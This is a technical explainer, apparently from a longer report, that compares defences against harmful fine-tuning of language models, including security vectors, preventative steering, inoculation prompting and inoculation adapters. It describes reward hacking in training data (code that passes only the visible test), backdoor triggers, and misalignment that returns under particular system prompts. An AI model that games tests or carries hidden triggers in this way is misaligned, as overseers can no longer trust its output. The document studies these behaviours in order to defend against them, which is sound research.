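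Only the 2023 version of the paper examines the length and learning rate of the backbone's fine-tuning, using the profiles mixed with 100 harmful examples. Zhou and colleagues found that the harmful score stayed low at most learning rates, however many epochs they ran. The exception was 0.005, the rate at which the vector weakened until they rebuilt it, but even there the score remained well below that of the unprotected model. They tested each model in this experiment on only 20 harmful prompts, which is enough to detect a large rise in the harmful score but not a modest one.

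### Comparison with other defences

Zhou and colleagues compared the security vector with three other ways of limiting the damage. They used 100 harmful examples for the chat model, and LIMA plus the same 100 examples for the base model. They report results for negated LoRA only for the chat model.

| Method | Chat model, harmful score | Chat model, MT-Bench | Base model, harmful score | Base model, MT-Bench |
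|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.28 | 6.38 | 4.20 | 5.40 |
| Safe replay | 2.41 | 6.61 | 3.74 | 5.31 |
| Negated LoRA, coefficient 0.3 | 1.23 | 6.02 | – | – |
| Negated LoRA, coefficient 0.5 | 2.46 | 1.17 | – | – |
| Unlearnable noise | 1.10 | 6.94 | 2.76 | 5.23 |
| Security vector | 1.01 | 6.67 | 1.97 | 5.69 |

Safe replay adds an equal number of refusals and other safe answers to the training data. It is easy to do and needs no change to the training program, but it helped the chat model only partly and the base model hardly at all. It also left much of the harm in place in Qi and colleagues' similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

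Negated LoRA uses a task vector, the difference between a model's weights after training on some behaviour and its weights before. Adding the task vector to a model should give it the behaviour, so subtracting it should take the behaviour away. With a LoRA adapter trained on harmful data, the task vector for one weight matrix is the product $BA$, and the corrected matrix is

$$W' = W - \lambda BA$$

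The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much to subtract. If harmful training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, a coefficient of 0.5 would lower that weight by 0.03 in the model being repaired.

Negated LoRA and security vectors both start with an adapter trained on harmful data. Removing a security vector restores weights the model already had, whereas negated LoRA subtracts the adapter, which produces weights that no training has reached and affects every input. Because the adapter has learned to write fluent, responsive answers to harmful questions, subtracting it can damage fluency and responsiveness in general. At a coefficient of 0.3, the harmful score fell to 1.23, with some loss of ability. At 0.5, the MT-Bench score fell to 1.17 and the harmful score rose again, to 2.46, although only 2% of answers were rated 5. The judge was probably giving middling scores to garbled text.

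Zhou and colleagues adapted the unlearnable noise from Huang and colleagues' method, adding optimised noise to the model's internal representation of each word instead of to image pixels. Because texts differ in length, they averaged the noise at each position. The noise worked about as well as the security vector on purely harmful data but did much worse on the mixture with LIMA. Zhou and colleagues suspect that they had not optimised it well enough for text.

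This contrast is a reason to give less weight to the runs on purely harmful data, where any method that prevents all learning would get a perfect harmful score. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Inoculation Adapters* that a learning rate of zero would prevent emergent misalignment. Only the mixed runs test whether a defence can block harmful learning while allowing the rest, and there the security vector had the lowest harmful score and the highest MT-Bench score of the methods compared. Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with filtering the data, which is probably what the software firm would try first.

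### Reading a harmful rate of 0%

If a model gives harmful answers to a proportion $p$ of requests, the probability of seeing none in 100 independent tests is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 3%. A result of zero in 100 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that received 10,000 such requests would comply with about 300. The other two sets of prompts also produced no answers rated 5, which narrows the range somewhat. In the learning-rate experiment, which used 20 prompts, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

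The harmful rate also counts only answers with the highest rating, so a model could give many answers rated 4 and still have a rate of 0%. The mean scores show that few answers were rated 4. After training on 100 harmful examples with the vector, the chat model's highest mean on any test set was 1.12. With no answer rated 5, at most 4% of the answers could have been rated 4.

Some of the published harmful rates are inconsistent. For the chat model trained on 100 harmful examples without a vector, Zhou and colleagues report 73% in their main results but 30% in their comparison with other defences. For the base model trained on LIMA plus 100 harmful examples, they report 74% without the vector and 22% with it in the main results, but 58% and 29% in the ablation study. The mean scores are identical in each case, so the conflicting rates appear to come from the same runs.

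The 29% can't be right. If 29 out of 100 answers were rated 5, the mean would be at least 2.16, even if the other 71 were all rated 1, but the reported mean is 1.97. Both the 29% and the 30% match the main results for the same runs on the hateful-speech prompts, so someone probably copied the neighbouring column. The mean scores are safer to use, and they support the same conclusions.

The results look better than a user should expect because Zhou and colleagues drew the examples for the vector, the harmful fine-tuning data and the main test prompts from the same dataset, using the same filter. No example appeared twice, but the harms were still of a kind the vector had been trained on. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) calls the work "a small demonstration" that the method generalises within a domain, which seems about right. The tables also give a single figure for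 each setting without a margin of error, so small differences between vectors may be due to chance.

The models are also small and old. *Inoculation Adapters* tests a method of the same form on newer models with up to 70 billion parameters, but trains a second adapter instead of the backbone.

### An independent test

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) compared their own defence with other methods, including security vectors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from the BeaverTails dataset, at three learning rates. A classifier trained on human labels then scored the answers to 300 unseen questions on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.05.

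| Learning rate | No vector, 1,000 / 10,000 examples | Security vector, 1,000 / 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.07 / 0.08 |
| 0.00006 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.37 |
| 0.00008 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.66 |

The security vector gave almost complete protection at the lowest learning rate, even against 10,000 examples, but lost most of its effect at the highest. Rosati and colleagues also trained the model to continue toxic text. In that experiment, the vector roughly halved the toxicity score at the highest learning rate, from 0.71 to 0.35.

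Rosati and colleagues tested security vectors without the min-min stage because they could not find enough detail about it in the security vectors paper. They trained the vector on the same examples as the attack, which favoured the defence by leaving no gaps in coverage for the attack to exploit. However, they had a competing defence to promote and no special reason to get the best out of this one.

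Still, the failures at higher learning rates fit what Zhou and colleagues saw at 0.005. The optimiser may be another cause. Rosati and colleagues used Adam, which rescales gradients much as Adafactor does, so on purely harmful data it may have magnified the small gradients that the vector left behind. Neither paper tests this explanation. Whatever the cause, the software firm can't assume that a vector will work at an untested learning rate.

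*Panacea* (2025), which proposes another defence, identifies a weakness in the security-vector objective. The procedure ensures that the harmful loss is low while the vector is on, but not that the loss is as high as possible when the vector is off. Panacea instead computes, during fine-tuning, a change to the weights that raises the harmful loss as much as it can, and applies that change after fine-tuning. The criticism is relevant to whether a fine-tuned backbone has picked up some compliance with harmful requests that the training loss doesn't reveal.

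How security vectors rank against other defences remains unclear. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, draws no firm conclusions about which kinds of defence work best, because researchers test on different datasets and no single evaluation covers all the attacks.

### Limits of the method

Zhou and colleagues did not test an adversary who knows about the vector and chooses data to get round it. The AdvBench experiment gives some idea of the risk, because an ordinary mismatch between two collections of harmful requests left a harmful rate of 29% even though nobody was trying to defeat the vector. The published results therefore support using a security vector against accidental contamination, but provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

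The Mistral run confirms that a security vector does not remove harmful behaviour the model already has, since the harmful rate was 6% before fine-tuning and 5% after it. The vector also protects the model only when the trainer switches it on, so a provider of hosted fine-tuning must run an extra adapter during every customer's training.

The security vector is itself a harmful adapter, and how closely the trainer must guard it depends on the model. For an open-weight model, a leak would add little danger, because anyone with the weights and a hundred harmful examples can train a similar adapter. For a proprietary model, the adapter is useless without the backbone, so the risk comes from people inside the company who have access to both. An engineer who forgets to remove the adapter before deployment could also do as much damage as a leak, because customers would then be using a model trained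 to comply with harmful requests.

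## Using a steering vector or an instruction instead of an adapter

To make a security vector, the developer has to train an adapter on harmful answers. Two methods from 2025 avoid this step. Preventative steering adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations during fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting adds a sentence requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. With either method, the developer leaves out the addition when the model is in use.

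### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which describes how to find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice or sycophancy. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) used the same method for an "evil" trait in *Shifting the Gradient*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, a set of questions under two system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They told the model to be evil in one prompt and helpful in the other. A judge model scored every answer for malice from 0 to 100. Grant and colleagues kept a pair of answers if the one from the evil prompt scored at least 50 and the one from the helpful prompt scored below 50.

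As a model processes text, each layer passes on a list of numbers for every token, its activations. Grant and colleagues averaged these over the evil answers and, separately, over the helpful ones. The steering vector for a layer is the difference:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{helpful}}$$

If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector would be (2, −1). Real activations have thousands of entries. During fine-tuning, the training program adds a multiple of the vector to the output of one layer $\ell$ at every token:

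$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \epsilon v$$

The coefficient $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the steering. Grant and colleagues usually set it to 2 and steered the 20th of the model's 28 layers. They then fine-tuned the model on 4,681 chat examples with malicious answers and tested it without the vector.

Ordinary fine-tuning on these data gave a malice score of 91.7. Steering lowered it to 63.3 at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. On a milder version of the data, a strength of 2 reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

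Strong steering also blocks learning that the trainer wants. Grant and colleagues tested this by rewriting the malicious answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. The unprotected model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. With steering at a strength of 2, the figure was 50.8%, and at strengths of 3 and above the model hardly learned the habit. The score of 2.8 therefore comes from a setting that would probably also stop the software firm's model from learning much of its job.

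Chen and Arditi (2025) found a smaller drawback in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught the same model 1,000 facts about events after its training cut-off, each in 20 rephrased conversations. Training a model to state facts it doesn't already know can also teach it to guess, and ordinary fine-tuning did make it hallucinate more. Adding the hallucination vector during training kept the hallucination score at its original level of about 20. The model then answered 79% of questions about the new facts correctly, compared with 93% after ordinary fine-tuning and 6% before training. The older alternative is to fine-tune normally and subtract the vector whenever the model is in use. Subtracting enough to reach the same hallucination score reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37% and also damaged general knowledge.

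Chen and Arditi also steered during training on harmless medical data, as a firm might do if it didn't know whether its data were clean. The model's general knowledge barely changed. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero, so this method, unlike a security vector, can reduce traits the model already had.

### Inoculation prompting

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) independently developed inoculation prompting and published it in the same month, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, and Tan and colleagues ran most of their experiments through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service.

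Suppose some of the firm's training data come from a programmer who cheated on automated tests. In one example from Wichers and colleagues, the task is to write a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, and the only test given is that the input 10 must return 2. The training answer is a function that always returns 2, so it passes the test without finding any divisors. Getting a good score without doing the task is called reward hacking.

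To inoculate the model, the trainer keeps the answer in each training example but changes the request. The trainer adds the sentence "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the prompt and asks for code that fails on every other case. After training, the user asks for ordinary code without that sentence. In one example, the task was to return the first element of every list in a collection. A normally trained model wrote out the expected result of the visible test, while the inoculated model wrote a loop that works for any collection.

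Like a security vector, the added sentence makes the unwanted answer probable before the model trains on it. If it raises the probability of the bare "2" after "return" from 0.02 to 0.90, the gradient on that token's score falls from 0.98 to 0.10. The sentence doesn't help predict the colons, indentation and function names, so the model learns those at the usual speed. The probabilities are invented, but the explanation matches the one Wichers and colleagues give.

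Qwen-2-7B was fine-tuned only on cheating solutions, and its code was then checked against the visible test and two hidden ones. All four inoculation prompts led to more correct solutions and less cheating than training without them, and with two of the four, the model solved more problems than it had before fine-tuning. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as a request not to use C#, worked much less well, as did training normally and asking for a general solution only afterwards, when the model was in use.

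Grant and colleagues measured the effect in a different setting. They fine-tuned a model on sycophantic answers, and it scored 94.1 out of 100 for sycophancy. With a single inoculation prompt in every training example, the score averaged 5.6 across nine different prompts.

Inoculation prompting can also reduce emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause it, including insecure code and a set of harmless but eccentric opinions about art. Broad misalignment nearly disappeared in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. To prevent that, the prompt has to describe the flaw in the code, as the prompts for the cheating solutions did.

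Inoculation can also weaken a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure programs, whose requests all contained an odd string of characters, with 6,000 secure ones. Telling the model that the assistant is evil only when an unusual token appears greatly reduced the trigger's effect, even though the instruction didn't specify the token. An instruction that called the assistant evil without mentioning a trigger had little effect.

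Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly affect how well it works. In an experiment with arithmetic problems where the user's proposed answer was always right, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against sycophancy than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". They recommend testing candidate prompts on the original model and choosing the one that brings out the most unwanted behaviour. Across four settings, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the behaviour and how well it worked as an inoculation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

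Qwen-2-7B was an exception to this rule. None of the prompts made the original model cheat, yet they still protected it. It had no instruction training, so it may have learned during fine-tuning to associate the prompt with cheating. A model with strong refusal training may refuse a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Riché and colleagues found that their prompts often failed to produce harmful advice or broad misalignment, and they chose the best of ten rephrasings, one that asked the model to play a villainous advisor. A security vector avoids this problem because the trainer can keep adjusting the adapter until it produces the behaviour.

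### Use in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts rather than from supplied answers. A program or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If the tests are easy to fool, the model can discover reward hacking by itself. An instruction that permits cheating may well increase cheating during training, since it affects what the model writes as well as what it learns. The trainer accepts this in the hope that the model won't cheat without the instruction.

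Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, but they cite work by Azarbal and colleagues in which changing the prompts during reinforcement learning reduced reward hacking. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production reinforcement learning, where it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) for this. Production training is a more realistic test than a small model trained on a few thousand examples, but the result leaves open whether the behaviour can return under particular prompts.

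### What the two methods do to the gradient

Wichers and colleagues describe preventative steering as a variant of inoculation prompting that changes activations instead of prompts. Grant and colleagues tested whether the two methods work alike and concluded that they are not interchangeable. In their main comparison, they used a strength of 2 for steering and a random choice of one of three "evil" instructions per example for inoculation. They chose these settings because both let through about half of the capital letters.

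| Measurement on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, strongly malicious data | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice score after fine-tuning | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Loss on the malicious answers, before fine-tuning | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| Push along the evil direction, before fine-tuning | +0.0122 | −0.0214 | +0.0023 |
| Change in the model's own activations along that direction, after fine-tuning | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |

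Inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave almost the same protection, but inoculation lowered the loss while steering raised it. The usual explanation for security vectors is that a low loss leaves the backbone little to learn. This explanation fits inoculation prompting but not preventative steering at this strength.

The third row of the table gives the cosine between the steering vector and the direction in which a training step would push the activations. A positive number means a push towards malice. Inoculation almost removed this push, and steering reversed it.

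A model with a single adjustable number shows how a vector can raise the loss and still protect. Let $x$ be the strength of the trait in the backbone's own activations, starting at 0, and suppose that the training answers fit best when the total strength is 0.75. With a vector of strength $\epsilon$ switched on, take the loss to be

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + \epsilon - 0.75)^2$$

Without a vector, the loss starts at 0.28 and training raises $x$. At $\epsilon = 0.75$, the loss is zero and training leaves $x$ unchanged. At $\epsilon = 2$, the loss starts at 0.78, higher than with no vector, and training lowers $x$ towards −1.25. When the trainer then removes the vector, the backbone has less of the trait than before training.

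The same link between loss and push holds in the real network. Since the program adds $\epsilon v$ at every token $t$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \langle \nabla_{h_t} L,\, v\rangle$$

The loss along this direction is therefore lowest where the total push changes from encouraging the trait to discouraging it. Grant and colleagues found the lowest loss at a strength of 0.75, so the example uses that number.

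However, the example predicts that a strength of 0.75 would stop all learning of malice, and Grant and colleagues still measured a score of 63.3 at a strength of 1. Malicious answers must teach the model through other directions as well. Their most direct experiment supports this. They trained the model for one epoch without any defence and altered the gradient along the evil direction at every layer:

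- When they forced the push to discourage malice, the score was 0.5 instead of 90.0.
- When they forced it to encourage malice, training on harmless data gave a score of 97.7, although the model's answers also became much less coherent.
- When they removed the push altogether, the score was 89.6, almost the same as with no change.

So a push against the trait can prevent learning, but removing the push towards it is not enough. Removing the part of the gradient along the trait direction during preventative steering raised the malice score from 23.6 to 43.2, so steering depends only partly on that part. Removing it during inoculation barely changed the score (1.2 and 1.1). How inoculation prompting affects the gradient in other directions remains unexplained.

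The difference matters most when a model has already learned the behaviour. Grant and colleagues made a model malicious, then continued training it on the same data. Compared with undefended training, steering lowered its score by 61.0 points, and inoculation with the three instructions lowered it by only 0.7. On a mildly malicious model, steering lowered the score by 28.2 points and a single fixed instruction lowered it by 4.8. If the firm's model already abuses customers, steering is more likely than inoculation to reduce the abuse.

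For preventing new learning, neither method is always better. On Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation held the malice score to 0.9, but steering left it at 55.8. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering reduced hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0. The choice of vector also matters. An evil vector gave some protection against sycophancy, but a sycophancy vector gave hardly any against malice. Measuring the push before training predicted this asymmetry, so trainers can use the measurement as a quick check when choosing a vector. The check isn't fully reliable, because the hallucination vector also reversed the push and still protected poorly.

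### When the behaviour becomes conditional

A model that behaves well without the training instruction may have learned to misbehave only when the prompt contains something like that instruction. Tan and colleagues saw signs of this in their first experiments, where telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could bring back broad misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions can also trigger misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with other system prompts. Telling it to be a direct, honest assistant was enough to produce misaligned answers, although the same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. A company that writes its own system prompt could therefore trigger the behaviour by accident.

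Their clearest figures come from a dataset that mixes 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked an ordinary fine-tuned model its name in the format of those 90 examples, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten made the claim at most 1% of the time. With the training instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the model, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes triggered the claim. With a different inoculation prompt, the claim returned only under very similar wording. The choice of prompt therefore affects how easily the behaviour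 comes back, as well as how well the model does on standard tests.

Conditional behaviour also occurs without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for answers formatted like code. Training on benign data after the harmful data left a smaller effect of the same kind.

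One explanation for inoculation is conditioning, in which a model that sees the same sentence in every example ties the behaviour to that sentence. A trainer could try to prevent this by rephrasing the instruction in each example, but the evidence that this helps is poor. In the sycophancy test by Grant and colleagues, drawing from three prompts at random gave a score of 41.1, compared with 5.6 for a single prompt. Perhaps part of the single prompt's protection came from conditioning, which rephrasing removed. Conditioning can't fully explain inoculation, though, because random or neutral sentences in the same place left at least 95% of the malice.

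Varying the wording doesn't reliably remove the triggers either. Dubiński and colleagues retested a dataset in which each user asks in different words for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 seemed safe after training on it, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar educational explanation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token in the training instructions and varies the sentence around it. Ordinary phrases that resembled those instructions still brought out misaligned behaviour, and an instruction that negated the training instructions often did too.

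Using the model's own answers as training data helps more, at least for some models. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on those answers with the same prompt. When given that exact prompt again, the fine-tuned model produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. It produced none with similar or opposite prompts. The approach also worked for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training answers reduced the effect without removing it. Both results are relevant to reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts and often on its own reasoning.

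These triggers are hard to find by reading prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that bring a behaviour back most strongly produce activations close to those from the model's inoculated training. Similarity of activations predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning. The study covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models and shows only a correlation, but it suggests that the firm should compare activations when choosing test prompts.

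Inoculation can also make a model more likely to comply with explicit requests for harm. Wichers and colleagues found that two of six inoculated models followed requests for the unwanted behaviour more readily than models trained without the instruction. They suggest adding refusals to the training data.

### Inoculating only part of the data

The simplest way to use inoculation prompting is to add the same instruction to every example, so the firm doesn't have to sort its support tickets. On clean data, Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the trained tasks, although one model became worse at following instructions in general. The greater risk is that the instruction also blocks good traits that appear alongside the bad one. When Grant and colleagues used the same "evil" prompt on every example, it blocked the harmless trait of writing in capital letters as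 well as the malice.

In a simple test of selective inoculation, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model gave Spanish answers to about 60% of new questions. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) develops this idea for examples that combine a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as a useful way of presenting a decision and dangerous medical advice. Those examples get a fixed inoculation prompt. Clean examples get other prompts, including ordinary descriptions of a helpful assistant, unrelated statements and instructions asking for the opposite of the unwanted trait. This should teach the model to associate the bad behaviour only with the inoculation prompt, not with any unusual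 system prompt. The paper claims that the method preserves the wanted traits and narrows the range of prompts that can trigger the unwanted one.

To use selective inoculation, the firm would first have to find the bad tickets, and it could then delete them instead. The method is therefore most useful when the bad examples also contain something the firm can't get elsewhere, such as correct technical advice in an abusive reply. If the firm's classifier misses some of the abusive tickets, the firm will train on them with a prompt that asks for a helpful assistant, and the model may learn abuse as its normal behaviour.

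### Side effects of steering on refusal

Chen and Arditi judged the side effects of preventative steering mainly by the models' general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also measured whether the models still refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourage hallucination, with the hallucination vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured attack success, the share of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test, that the model carried out.

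| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The vector was meant to reduce hallucination, but it affected refusal much more. Most of the change in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96 on every model. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so trainers would not have noticed the effect on refusal from the tests they usually run.

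In this case the side effect made the models safer. Steering may partly have restored refusal behaviour that fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have damaged. The improvement also didn't extend to every kind of request. On XSTest, a different set of unsafe prompts, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25–43% of requests under strong steering.

With a sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. For the Llama model, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. For the larger Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench did not change overall, and compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and give no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the drops in the table are probably too large and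 consistent for that.

The number of layers steered may explain why Tang and colleagues had only a weak effect on hallucination itself, while Chen and Arditi reported success. Chen and Arditi steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered only one. Grant and colleagues also steered a single layer and got little protection against hallucination. The training data may matter too, because teaching a model true facts is different from training it on made-up answers.

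Tang and colleagues scored refusals only on unsafe requests, so their results don't show whether the steered models also began to refuse harmless ones. The software firm would need to test this before letting such a model answer its customers.

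## Inoculation adapters, and how to choose among the removable safeguards

An instruction can only bring out behaviour that a model is able and willing to produce, and it may leave a trigger behind. In June 2026, Riché and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by replacing the instruction with a LoRA adapter that carries the unwanted trait, which they call an inoculation adapter. It works much like a security vector, except that training updates a second adapter and leaves the backbone fixed.

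### Making and using the adapter

In one experiment, the training data gave dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. Riché and colleagues wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. They worked in three steps:

1. They took 5,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and had another model rewrite the answers to make them grossly misaligned. They trained a LoRA adapter on the result.
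2. They fixed this adapter and left it switched on. They then attached a second, untrained adapter, the task adapter, and trained only that one on the French sports advice.
3. They discarded the first adapter and used the original model with the task adapter.

The inoculation adapter already makes misaligned answers more probable, so the task adapter should mostly need to learn French. In most of the experiments, the loss at the start of task training was lower with the inoculation adapter attached, as this explanation predicts.

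| | Security vector | Inoculation adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What learns the task | the backbone | a second LoRA adapter |
| Examples used to make it | 100 | about 5,000 (48,000 in one case) |
| Min-min stage | yes | no |
| Penalty on unrelated prompts | in the 2024 version only | no |
| Source of its training data | same dataset as the main harmful data | always a different dataset |

Riché and colleagues present their method as an extension of inoculation prompting. They don't cite Zhou and colleagues, so they probably arrived at the idea independently.

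The missing penalty may matter. When Zhou and colleagues left it out, their model learned almost no harmful behaviour but became a much worse assistant. The plain inoculation adapter similarly suppresses the unwanted trait strongly but also holds back the wanted one. Adding the penalty might help, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Keeping the task in its own adapter lets the software firm delete that adapter and start again if the model turns out to be abusive.

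### The gated versions

The plain inoculation adapter is on for every token, even where the unwanted trait is irrelevant. The task adapter may then learn the wanted skill in a form that depends on the inoculation adapter, so that some of the skill disappears when the trainer removes the inoculation adapter. Riché and colleagues therefore built two versions that learn when to turn the inoculation adapter down.

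In the gated inoculation adapter (GIA), a small trainable gate reads the model's activations $x$ at each token. The gate multiplies each of the $r$ numbers in $Ax$, where $r$ is the adapter's rank, by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$g(x) = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \Delta(x) = B\,\big(g(x) \odot Ax\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\Delta(x)$ is what the adapter adds to the layer. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to lower the loss on the task data, so the gate should open where the unwanted trait helps to predict the answer and close elsewhere.

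Every gate starts half open, so the task adapter can learn the trait before the gate has adjusted. In the earlier one-logit example, an adapter that adds 8 to the logit delays harmful learning to about 2,960 steps. If a half-open gate cuts this to 4, the delay is only about 59 steps. This is probably why Riché and colleagues train the gates at 30 times the task adapter's learning rate.

The complementary-gated version (CGIA) also turns the task adapter down wherever it turns the inoculation adapter up. With $u$ for the unwanted trait and $t$ for the task, the two adapters together add

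$$\Delta(x) = B_u\big(g(x) \odot A_u x\big) + B_t\big((1-g(x)) \odot A_t x\big)$$

If the gate for a token is at 0.9, the inoculation adapter works at 90% strength and the task adapter at 10%, so the task adapter learns less from that token. But the trainer removes the gates after training, and the task adapter then works at full strength on every token. Any part of the unwanted trait that it learned at 10% strength becomes ten times stronger. This may be why CGIA suppresses the unwanted trait less well than the other two versions, although Riché and colleagues don't test this explanation.

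### Comparison over nine setups

Riché and colleagues compared the three versions with four other defences, using models from five families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each of nine setups, the training data showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | stating how confident it is | poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | citing academic sources | misalignment from medical advice |
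| OLMo-2-32B | technical vocabulary | misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | advertising products | misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | capital letters | hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, base version | capital letters | sycophancy |

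Two of the four rival defences were inoculation prompting and preventative steering. The third, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), takes the unwanted concept out of the model's activations during training, whereas steering adds more of it. To find the concept, Riché and colleagues compared activations with and without the inoculation adapter on the same text. They extracted the five main directions of difference at each of three layers, and a judge model picked those that represented the unwanted trait. During training, the program then removes the part of each activation that lies along the chosen directions:

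$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

The columns of $Q$ are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. With a single direction (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The task adapter can't use the removed directions while it learns. As with steering, the trainer stops removing them after training.

The last rival, KL regularisation, penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour:

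$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, KL(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{original}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model during training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Riché and colleagues computed the penalty on ordinary instructions unrelated to the task. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to keep their security vector from changing unrelated answers, but here it restrains the model that learns the task.

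To average over such different traits, Riché and colleagues put every result on a common scale. $D$ measures the wanted trait and $U$ the unwanted one:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{D_{\text{method}} - D_{\text{original}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{original}}}, \qquad \text{leakage} = \frac{U_{\text{method}} - U_{\text{original}}}{U_{\text{undefended}} - U_{\text{original}}}$$

The "clean" model is trained on a version of the data without the unwanted trait, and the "undefended" model is trained on the full data without a defence. Suppose the original model answers in French 0% of the time, the clean model 90% and the defended model 72%. Retention is then 0.8. If 40% of the undefended model's answers are misaligned and the defence reduces this to 10%, leakage is 0.25.

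On average, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or steering. GIA kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed the unwanted one more strongly. CGIA kept about as much of the wanted trait as undefended training and suppressed the unwanted one about as well as steering. CAFT and KL regularisation did worse on the two measures combined, and KL regularisation came last among the four rivals.

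The size of the advantage over steering and inoculation prompting is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide, and the results varied greatly between setups. Some experimental choices favoured the competing methods. For example, Riché and colleagues kept the best of three inoculation prompts in each of the four misalignment setups, but made only one inoculation adapter per setup. However, they designed three of the nine setups to be hard for inoculation prompting.

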